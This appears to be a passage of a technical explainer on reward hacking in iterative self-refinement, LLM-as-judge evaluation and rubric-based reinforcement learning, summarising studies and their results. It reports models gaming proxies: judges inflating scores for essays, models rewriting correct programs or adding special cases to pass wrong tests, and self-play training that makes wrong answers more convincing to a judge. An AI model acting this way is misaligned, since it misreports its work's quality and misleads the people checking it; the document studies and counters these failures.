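Iterative refinement starts each round from the result of the last one, as the least successful version of iterated RLHF does, but it changes only the text and not the weights. In the usual loop, a judge criticises each draft in words and often scores it, and the model uses the criticism to write the next version. The judge is often the same model with a different prompt. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) made this version well known, using one model to draft, criticise and revise without extra training. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) puts Self-Refine's gains at 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task.

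Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used critique and revision for alignment. A model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It then criticised each answer against a principle from a written list, the constitution, and rewrote the answer to address the criticism. After several rounds, Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the revised answers. The critiques in this step gave no score to maximise, but the new model could still learn any habit the revisions shared.

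### Why revision can go further than selection

Revision has no equivalent of best-of-n's limit on KL divergence, so small changes can add up quickly over several rounds.

Suppose a judge rewards five stock phrases, and each appears independently in 1% of first drafts. All five appear together in one draft in ten billion, so best-of-n would need billions of samples to find one. If each revision adds one phrase at the judge's request, five rounds are enough. The KL divergence of the revised drafts from the reference model is then at least 23 nats, compared with at most about 0.8 for best-of-5.

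A model that revises its answer also gets more information from the judge than it would under best-of-n, where it never sees its scores. A written critique explains what would raise the score, so it may pass on the judge's mistaken preferences as advice.

Finally, a simple revision loop returns the last version, even if an earlier one was better. Best-of-n at least returns the answer that scored highest.

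### Essays that improved only for the judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's scores with human scores as a model revised essays. The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a language model played the author and another played the judge. Both had the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. In each round, the judge gave feedback and scores out of ten, and the author rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, including the original.

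The researchers also varied how many previous rounds each copy could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three, which made four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model. They ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both released before the end of 2023.

Twenty-three annotators with a background in the humanities marked the essays using the same rubric. Each version received marks from three annotators, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence, so they could not reward an essay for following earlier advice. Another copy of the model, the offline judge, also marked each version without seeing the history, and its marks were never shown to the author.

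With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop scored the original essays about the same as the annotators, but scored the revised essays much higher. Its scores rose and then levelled off, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the annotators'. Both judges were the same model with the same rubric, so the model overrated the essays only when its context included the conversation that had produced them.

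Both the judge and the annotators thought grammar and punctuation kept improving. On the other parts of the rubric, the annotators saw no further improvement after the first round, or saw a decline in the last few rounds.

Even a small revision could raise the marks. In one sequence, a student had written about leading a school choral-speaking team, and the judge asked for deeper reflection. The author strengthened some wording in the opening paragraph and added two sentences at the end about building trust and inspiring others. The mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author returned the text unchanged, and the judge lowered the mark for depth to 8 and the mark for detail from 9 to 7.

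The gap between judge and annotators depended on whether the two copies saw the same history. It was clear when each saw one previous round, and larger when each saw three. When one copy saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. So a long history alone was not enough to cause the problem.

Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way, until they settle on text that both overrate. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. Each combination also had only 23 essays, so a real gap could have failed to reach significance.

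GPT-4 inflated its marks too, but less, and the human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The same model always wrote and judged the essays, so the experiment does not show how well an unrelated model would judge them. In their paper *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Xu, Zhu and colleagues found similar score inflation. They measured true quality mostly by comparing outputs with reference texts.

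A loop can also do harm when its score is accurate. In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues had a model revise tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers. The tweets became more engaging, but also more toxic. The score left out toxicity, so measuring engagement more accurately would not have made the tweets less toxic. Jane Pan and colleagues distinguish this from their own result, in which the essays got worse by the same rubric that the judge was using.

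### How one wrong draft leads to another

On tasks with a right answer, each round of revision corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Let p be the accuracy before a round, a the share of right answers that stay right, and b the share of wrong answers that the round corrects. Then

accuracy after the round = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a and b stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches b / (1 − a + b) from any starting point. For example, if each round spoils 10% of the right answers (a = 0.9) and corrects 20% of the wrong ones (b = 0.2), accuracy approaches 67%. A model that starts at 50% improves to 55% after one round, while one that starts at 80% drops to 76%.

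In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that b can be much lower than a model's ability to solve the same problems from scratch. They tested 11 models on maths, science, code and puzzles, using problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. Each model received a wrong solution, with instructions to check it step by step and then write a correct one. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

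| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The two strongest models lost little accuracy. With 16 attempts per problem, GPT-5 gave 12 fewer correct answers out of 208 after one wrong draft, and on another competition it did slightly better with a wrong draft than without one. Both models date from 2025, and the effect may differ in current models.

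These figures imply that a round of revision would lower GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy if it made more than about 17% of the right answers wrong. The estimate assumes that the wrong drafts in the test were typical of the model's own. When Cheng and colleagues ran the loop on this model's own answers, with no score to optimise, accuracy fell gradually over the rounds, whereas majority voting over independent answers steadily raised it.

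The researchers studied how a draft influences the next answer using the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Each solution can be written as a tree, and the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how much two solutions differ. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it. The models were reusing parts of the draft's reasoning even when generating a new solution.

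Accuracy on most tasks still dropped when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it. In cases where the model itself had correctly rejected the draft, the Nemotron models recovered much of their lost accuracy and sometimes exceeded their original accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly.

Javaji and colleagues had four models revise their work over 12 turns, giving each model only its previous answer and a short instruction, such as to improve it. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests up to 90% of the time on the first turn. Pass rates then fell quickly, often to nearly zero by the fourth turn, and some programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. The later prompts left out the original task, which may explain part of the drop, because a model could easily remove something the tests required.

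In mathematics, by contrast, accuracy rose over the 12 turns, from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 6.9% to 40.5% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Asking for a more detailed explanation of each step helped most, taking Llama to 82%. That is surprisingly high for such a small model on olympiad-level problems. A Gemini model graded the answers against the correct solutions, and some of the rise could reflect its leniency towards long explanations.

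### When the tests are wrong

Feedback from outside the model, such as the result of running a program, avoids the problem of a judge that shares the writer's mistakes. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such feedback on programming-contest problems. A model wrote a program, saw one test it had failed from a set of four visible tests, and tried again, up to eight times. A separate set of hidden tests measured true quality. When the visible tests were correct, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that the researchers had trained for such revisions raised its score on the hidden tests from 46.6% to 56.9%.

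They then swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests. A correct program now failed both, so a model that had solved the problem always received a wrong test as feedback. The table shows accuracy on the hidden tests, which remained correct.

| Model | First attempt | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 3 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 73.4% | 78.1% |
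| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 59.7% | 55.3% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on correct tests | 47.0% | 41.5% | 43.8% | 42.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on correct and wrong tests | 47.7% | 50.6% | 51.4% | 51.8% | 50.5% |

GPT-5 changed correct programs to satisfy wrong tests, then often undid the changes when the next failing test was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often added new mistakes to earlier ones, although it had kept improving on the original tests.

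In one case, feedback led a model to stop treating 2 as prime in a program for recognising prime numbers. The program then failed an incorrect test that classed 0 as prime, and the model added a special case for 0. Such obvious shortcuts were fairly rare for most models. More often, a model reinterpreted the problem so that the incorrect test seemed to make sense, and ended up solving a different problem.

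Reinforcement learning on correct feedback made the Qwen3 model change programs to satisfy wrong tests more often. Chen and colleagues counted 229 cases in the original model and 855 after this training. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training reduced the count to 85. This did not reduce accuracy on the same kind of problem with correct tests, but accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by about half a point. The researchers created the wrong tests for training and evaluation in the same way, so the model may be less robust to other kinds of faulty feedback.

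### Revising the instructions

A loop can also revise a standing prompt. In the defect-finding system described in the first section, a new prompt raised the judge's pass rate but not the system's precision. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adds that the record of earlier prompt changes gave the optimiser no hint that the judge was sensitive to keywords. The optimiser found this sensitivity anyway, because imitating the judge's wording was an easier way to raise the score than identifying defects precisely.

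Improving the judge's own prompt to fix this can fail in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a failed attempt in which developers spent six rounds calibrating a code-quality judge against 54 expert-labelled repositories. They tightened the score definitions, told the judge to cap the score for known kinds of defect, and had it reason through its checks. In a related case, a judge tuned on ten examples fit those ten but did not match human judgement more generally.

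If a score cap appears only in the judge's prompt, the judge may fail to apply it or let other considerations override it. A program that calculates the final score can enforce the cap, at least for defects it can detect by a fixed rule.

### What limits the damage

The evidence is strongest for correct outside feedback, which can produce large gains and does not depend on the model's opinion of its own work. When the tests were wrong, even GPT-5's final answer was worse than its first attempt. Developers who rely on tests therefore need a way to question a failing test, or to let the model report that the test contradicts the task.

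Hiding the history from the judge only requires starting a new conversation for each evaluation. The essay experiment provides some evidence that this helps, because the offline judge's scores stayed close to the annotators'. But that judge's scores were never used to guide the revisions. A judge that does guide them may start to overrate the essays even without seeing the history, and hiding the history would not correct a bias towards particular keywords.

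Another option is to keep the earlier draft unless the new one is better. If the comparison were perfect, a would equal 1 in the formula above, and accuracy could never fall. With an imperfect judge, the rule repeats the judge's mistakes. It would not have protected the GPT-3.5 essays, because the judge in the loop preferred the later versions. It could also fail with the incorrect tests, since a correct program passed two of the four visible tests and one that added a special case for a wrong test could pass three.

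Restarting removes a bad draft's influence by leaving the draft out of the next prompt. On the AIME 2025 problems, GPT-OSS-20B was right 51.9% of the time from a fresh start and 18.8% after a wrong draft. If a pass/fail checker decides when to restart, the procedure is the same as resampling and has the same accuracy ceiling. Restarting also discards any useful work in the draft.

Cheng and colleagues tried to keep the useful parts of a wrong draft. Before solving the problem, the model either revised the draft or kept only the steps that looked correct and useful. The table shows GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on selected problems from HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, and on the science questions in GPQA. In the "wrong draft" column, the model received the draft without an instruction to check it, so that the comparison is fair.

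| Problems | No draft | Wrong draft | Draft revised first | Draft filtered first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |
| GPQA | 47.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |

Both methods helped, but neither was consistently better, and each at least doubled the compute used. Only revision on HMMT did better than starting without a draft.

The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again after finding an error in a draft. When the draft was wrong, accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. The trained model also made worse use of correct drafts, so training raised b in the formula but lowered a.

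Stopping early is simpler still, but the right number of rounds varies between tasks. The programs in the 12-turn experiment were best at the first turn, and most qualities of the GPT-3.5 essays stopped improving after one round of revision. The mathematics answers improved late, at least by the Gemini grader's scores. With GPT-5 and the wrong tests, stopping after two revisions worked better than stopping after one or three.

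### Keeping only high-scoring drafts

Reward-filtered sequential sampling combines revision with best-of-n. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, describe a loop in which a reward model scores every new answer, and only answers above a threshold go into the prompt for later attempts. The system returns the highest-scoring answer from any round, so a late mistake does not automatically replace an earlier success.

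Iterative refinement can save samples when one approach to a problem is rare but much better than the others. Suppose 2% of a model's answers use an approach that works once in 200 attempts, and the other approaches never work. Independent sampling then needs about 10,000 samples on average to find a right answer. If the reward model scores this approach above the others, refinement finds two examples of it after about 100 samples. If two examples are enough to make the model continue with that approach, it needs about 200 more samples to find a right answer.

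Yu and colleagues tested two small Qwen3 models on mathematics and science problems, with at most three earlier answers in the prompt. The filtered loop generally did better than both best-of-n and a loop that kept recent answers regardless of score. On three of the five benchmarks, the other methods gradually caught up as the number of samples grew. The unfiltered loop did slightly worse than best-of-n on the easier problems in MATH-500 but better on the hardest ones, where a first answer is more likely to need correcting.

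Keeping only previous answers that reached a score threshold worked better than always keeping the three highest-scoring ones, especially with few samples. On a difficult problem, all three could be wrong, and the model would then keep imitating them. The filtered loop behaved like best-of-n until an answer reached the threshold, because it kept nothing before then. Thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 worked about equally well on MATH-500, while 0.90 and 0.99 did worse.

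The method can also amplify the reward model's mistakes. In the example above, suppose the reward model overrates an approach that never works. Answers that use it enter the prompt, later answers imitate them, and the model stops trying the approach that could succeed. Best-of-n might return a bad answer too, but that answer would not affect the other samples.

Yu and colleagues give this warning themselves, and suggest using a cautious lower estimate of the reward or a different threshold for each question. Their theoretical guarantees do not cover the problem, because they measure success with the same reward that the loop uses to filter answers. In the experiments, the main reward model assessed the reasoning steps as well as the whole answer. With a reward model that scored only the whole answer, accuracy fell slightly at large sample budgets, and the researchers suspect over-optimisation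 was the cause.

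## Why do language-model judges and rubrics reward convincing but worse answers?

An LLM judge often has to grade an answer without seeing a correct one. It can then only assess how right the answer looks, so a wrong answer with a good explanation may pass. The GPT-3.5 judge described earlier overrated essays it had helped revise, but judges can also overrate answers they had no part in producing.

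Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can read images. Each judge received an image, a question and a proposed answer, either alone or with an explanation supporting it. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they appeared alone, but only 29.7% of the same answers with a plain explanation. Explanations that used persuasion techniques had almost the same effect (29.9%).

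The judges also accepted more right answers when these came with explanations. They had become more lenient, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the problem. Generic filler in place of an explanation did not make the judges more lenient, which suggests that specific support for the answer mattered.

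Many of the questions were hard for the judges, which could answer only about half of them on their own. But persuasive explanations also worked on a set of easy questions that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time. On those questions, the share of wrong answers the judges rejected fell from 84% to 77%.

### Training a model to convince its own judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied what happens when a model optimises its answers against such a judge. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 maths problems from GSM8K, then judged them itself without seeing the correct answers. Zhou used DPO to train the model to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and ran two rounds of this self-play.

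The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning. This kept accuracy near 20%, although the same model could solve about 93% of the problems when it worked through them. To audit the judge, Zhou compared the final answers with the correct ones, which neither the judge nor the training process had access to. Zhou calls this check a hidden anchor.

Averaged over three training runs, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. In one of the runs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%.

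The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that passed before it, so the model had not simply learned to write more. They had a clean structure but faulty arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge approved, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by three points. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

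### How large the gap can get

The gap between pass rate and accuracy has a simple upper limit. With accuracy p, true-positive rate T and false-positive rate F, as for the pass/fail checkers above,

pass rate = pT + (1 − p)F

gap = pass rate − p = (1 − p)F − p(1 − T)

F cannot exceed 1, and the term after the minus sign cannot be negative, so

gap ≤ 1 − p

A judge can overstate a model's accuracy by at most 10 points if the model is right 90% of the time, but by up to 80 points if it is right 20% of the time. This limit must hold because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments show how close the overstatement comes to the limit. The table calculates the limit from accuracy before training, which works because training barely changed accuracy.

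| Task | Model | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | Qwen3-4B | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| GSM-Plus maths, with reasoning | Qwen3-4B | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA, factual questions | Qwen3-4B | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

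The judge's initial strictness also matters. Llama 3.1 8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and self-play widened the gap less than for Qwen3-4B. The risk is therefore greatest when a model often fails and its judge is lenient.

Even then, training does not always lead the writer model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two, while accuracy did not change significantly in any run. Each audit covered 256 problems, and several of Zhou's other tests covered only 128.

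### Best-of-n without training

Selection alone can produce the same gap. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, this time with normal reasoning, write 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench programming problems. The same model judged the programs, and hidden unit tests measured whether they worked.

With one program per problem, the judge approved about 47% of the programs, but only 27% passed the unit tests, a gap of 20 points. When the judge chose among 16 programs per problem, it approved about 88% of those selected, but only 29% passed the tests, and the gap grew to 59 points. A developer without the tests would have seen only the rise in approval and might have concluded that the extra sampling was working.

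In a separate audit, this judge accepted correct programs about twice as often as incorrect ones, yet using it to select answers barely helped. This is probably partly because the correct programs were concentrated on easier problems. A judge can accept answers to easy problems more often without being able to pick the best of several answers to the same problem.

Stronger judges reduced the gap but did not close it. When Qwen3-8B judged the same programs, the gap was still 38 points at n = 16. The wording of the instructions could matter more than the choice of judge. On the same programs, Llama 3.1 8B understated the success rate by 11 points with a strict prompt and overstated it by 72 points with a lenient one.

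### Why a panel of judges shares the weakness

Zhou also asked judges from three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) to mark Qwen3-4B's GSM8K answers. After self-play, the three judges unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. Requiring unanimity was hardly better than using the strictest judge alone, which accepted 57% in the single run. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted 77%.

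Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the training, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Reward-model ensembles have the same weakness when their members share a mistake. If each of three judges independently has a 60% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, all three accept it 22% of the time and a majority accepts it 65% of the time. If a more convincing version raises each judge's chance to 95%, these figures rise to 86% and 99%.

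Zhou proves a general version of this for any panel rule under which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection, including averages, majorities and unanimity. If every judge becomes more likely to accept an answer as it looks more plausible, the panel does too, and when every judge is almost certain to accept, so is the panel.

The proof assumes that all the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility. Real judges only partly do, and the correlations between their mistakes in this experiment were moderate, from 0.29 to 0.38. The proof also does not cover panels where a judge uses another method, such as running a program.

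### Making the judge answer first

The most effective remedy in Zhou's experiments was to make the judge write down its own answer first, then accept the submitted answer only if the two matched. Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers this way, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain.

If the judge's answer is independent, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The judge that was told to recompute had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, so the submitted answer must have influenced the judge's own answer.

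The comparison used only 128 problems, so 1.2% of the wrong answers is about one answer. A larger test supports the result. Zhou had the judge solve all 1,319 test problems without seeing the submitted answers, then compared its answers with the submitted ones. This procedure accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

Some of the benefit may come from a higher token limit. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge had to finish within 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problems independently could reason for up to 2,048.

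Zhou also used these independent answers as the training reward for Qwen3-4B. Across three runs, the reward accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. This prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed about the same.

Having the judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the task. On the programming problems, this step reduced the gap for the 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 points, but raised it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. If the judge tends to fail on the same problems as the writer, its average accuracy will also overstate the method's safety.

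Cai and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they told image-reading judges to answer the question first. This raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by a relative 13%, and the effect varied between judges. Simply telling the judges to be conservative raised it by 25%.

Finally, the answers must be easy to match. Two solvers can agree that the result is 42, but two good pieces of medical advice may have almost no sentences in common. For open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice, developers often use rubrics instead.

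### Errors in applying a rubric

A rubric divides a judgement into smaller ones. A judge checks each criterion, such as "recommends seeing a doctor within 24 hours", and the score is

rubric score = total weight of the satisfied criteria / total weight of all criteria

A worse answer can score well because the judge gives it credit for a criterion it does not meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

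The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The judge that scored answers against the rubrics was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

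At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge was rejected by all three stronger judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The two training judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of all the mistakes, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge credited a point that the answer had only implied or left incomplete. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point.

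*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) found that judges even give credit for missing content. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation, and a criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marks the criterion as satisfied.

To measure this, they took 1,000 answers that had received credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the relevant criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers it had originally credited, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. Deleting only generic statements left 93% to 95% of the credit in place, so the required content affected the judges, but not very much. The test assumes that GPT-5.5 removed everything that met the criterion.

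### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after training on medical questions with the stronger judge. The three evaluation judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

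On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors and other undesirable content. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria for mentioning facts and one for making no false claims, all with equal weight. A careful answer that mentions five of the facts and makes no false claims scores 60%, while a padded answer that mentions eight and makes several false claims scores 80%.

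During training, answers changed in line with these incentives. The share of criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for criteria that required including something, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for criteria that required avoiding something. Answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix the problem. They also ran each training configuration only once.

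The judges without a rubric could also be wrong. However, Zhou notes that LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, and these judges preferred the shorter ones, so it is harder to attribute their verdict to that bias.

Adding up graded scores across criteria can introduce another error. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that equal weights do not give criteria equal influence. A judge might score an answer ten points higher for meeting a clear criterion but only two points higher for meeting a vague one. Meeting the clear criterion would then count for more than meeting four vague ones. Rescaling every criterion to the same gap made rankings less accurate, partly because it magnified noise in the vague ones. Limiting extreme differences between answers worked better.

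### Stricter and more consistent marking

Fan and Yoon reduce false credit by asking the judge for three scores per criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the available evidence supports it. They use the lowest of the three scores. An answer that sounds satisfactory but omits the content might get 0.9, 0 and 0.8, so it would receive no credit for that criterion.

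Their full method, MetaRubric, also changes the rubric between stages of training. It gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails, and it rewrites ambiguous criteria. Each rewrite must improve agreement with a panel of reference judges and preserve the original requirement. Another part of the reward depends on whether a small model can answer factual questions from the response alone.

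MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, from 72.4% with ordinary GRPO to 78.4% for Qwen3-4B, and from 51.6% to 72.0% for a small Gemma model. But other training algorithms, without MetaRubric's changes, reached 76.6% and 70.8% respectively. For Qwen3-8B, MetaRubric beat the best of them by only 0.2 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

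On the hardest questions in HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, Qwen3-4B scored 13.0% with MetaRubric and 10.6% with ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Updating the rubric during training therefore seems to have contributed more than the stricter scoring.

*RAR²* (2026) handles inconsistent verdicts by repeating each check several times and ignoring a criterion for a given prompt if differences between answers could mostly be random variation in the judge's verdicts. These unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.7% on HealthBench with this filtering, compared with 46.2% when training averaged the repeated verdicts and kept every criterion.

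Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Making the judge always choose its most probable output made its verdicts more stable but reduced their agreement with human experts by more than 15%. A judge that consistently treats a confident tone as evidence would pass a consistency filter.

### Changing the criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All answers to a prompt are still scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A model might, for example, learn to satisfy "well organised" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. If half the criteria are left out at random, that trick is rewarded only about half the time, while a generally better answer scores well under most selections of criteria.

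Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used to measure their quality on separate benchmarks. When trained on the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter model's Claude score on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while its GPT-4o-mini score kept rising to 72%. The table compares training on the full rubric with training with dropout, which removes about half the criteria. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

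| Model | Benchmark | Full rubric, peak | Full rubric, late | Dropout, peak | Dropout, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HealthBench-Hard | 31.2% | 28.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| 8B | ResearchQA | 67.5% | 50.4% | 69.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B | HealthBench-Hard | 27.9% | 23.2% | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| 4B | ResearchQA | 63.2% | 41.6% | 63.4% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 19.8% | 16.3% | 19.8% | 16.3% |
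| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 50.3% | 34.4% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

Dropout mostly reduced the decline after the peak. A developer who stopped each run at its best point would gain at most about two points from dropout in these settings. Even with dropout, the decline was large on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, where the 8-billion-parameter model lost 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout.

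Dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria helped on the medical task, but dropping 60% did slightly worse than using the full rubric. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers, as another method does, also did worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

Dropout works less well when criteria in a rubric overlap. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It improved quality further at every model size on both benchmarks.

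### Teaching the rubric to separate good answers

*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that dropout leaves the rubric's defects in place, and proposes repairing rubrics before training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, also improve the rubric in advance, focusing on how well it distinguishes between good answers.

Their reason is that the ideal solution to the RLHF objective concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β = 0.1. The top tenth of the reference model's answers then make up 63% of the optimised model's output, and the bottom half make up less than 1%. Ranking mistakes therefore matter much more among the best answers than among poor ones.

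The difficulty is that a model rarely writes excellent answers before training. Zhang and colleagues therefore collect answers from stronger models and improve the rubric in three steps:

1. Score all the collected answers with the current rubric and take the top two.
2. Ask a language model what distinguishes them.
3. Add the difference to the rubric as a new or more precise criterion, and repeat.

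Two strong answers to one medical question scored the same until the method added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met.

The researchers used these rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The last column shows how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two strong answers was better, with ties counted as wrong.

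| Rubric | Health, win rate | Finance, win rate | Agreement on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined with four excellent, more varied pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

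Better examples produced better rubrics. In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined rapidly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined only late. However, varied pairs gave the best win rates despite slightly lower agreement on strong answers, so agreement does not explain the whole improvement.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers, which could exaggerate the gains. HealthBench is a check on this because physicians wrote its rubrics. Scores on HealthBench rose from 0.300 with GPT-4.1's initial rubrics to 0.351 with its most refined ones.

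The refined rubrics may still reward padding. An analysis of changes to the health rubrics found that 16.7% of changes required the answer to state something explicitly, while 6.6% added penalties or prohibitions. Comparing two excellent answers often reveals something useful that one left out, but is less likely to reveal the false or irrelevant material that a model may add later in training, because excellent answers contain little of it.

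## How can one tell when to stop optimising?

To tell when to stop, a developer needs a second measure that is not used in the optimisation, such as hidden tests, expert marks or a judge from another model family. The proxy score cannot show this, because it usually keeps rising after true quality has peaked. For best-of-n, one large pool of answers per prompt is enough to estimate quality at every n. For training and iterative refinement, the developer has to measure quality separately at each checkpoint or round.

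### Drawing the curve from one pool

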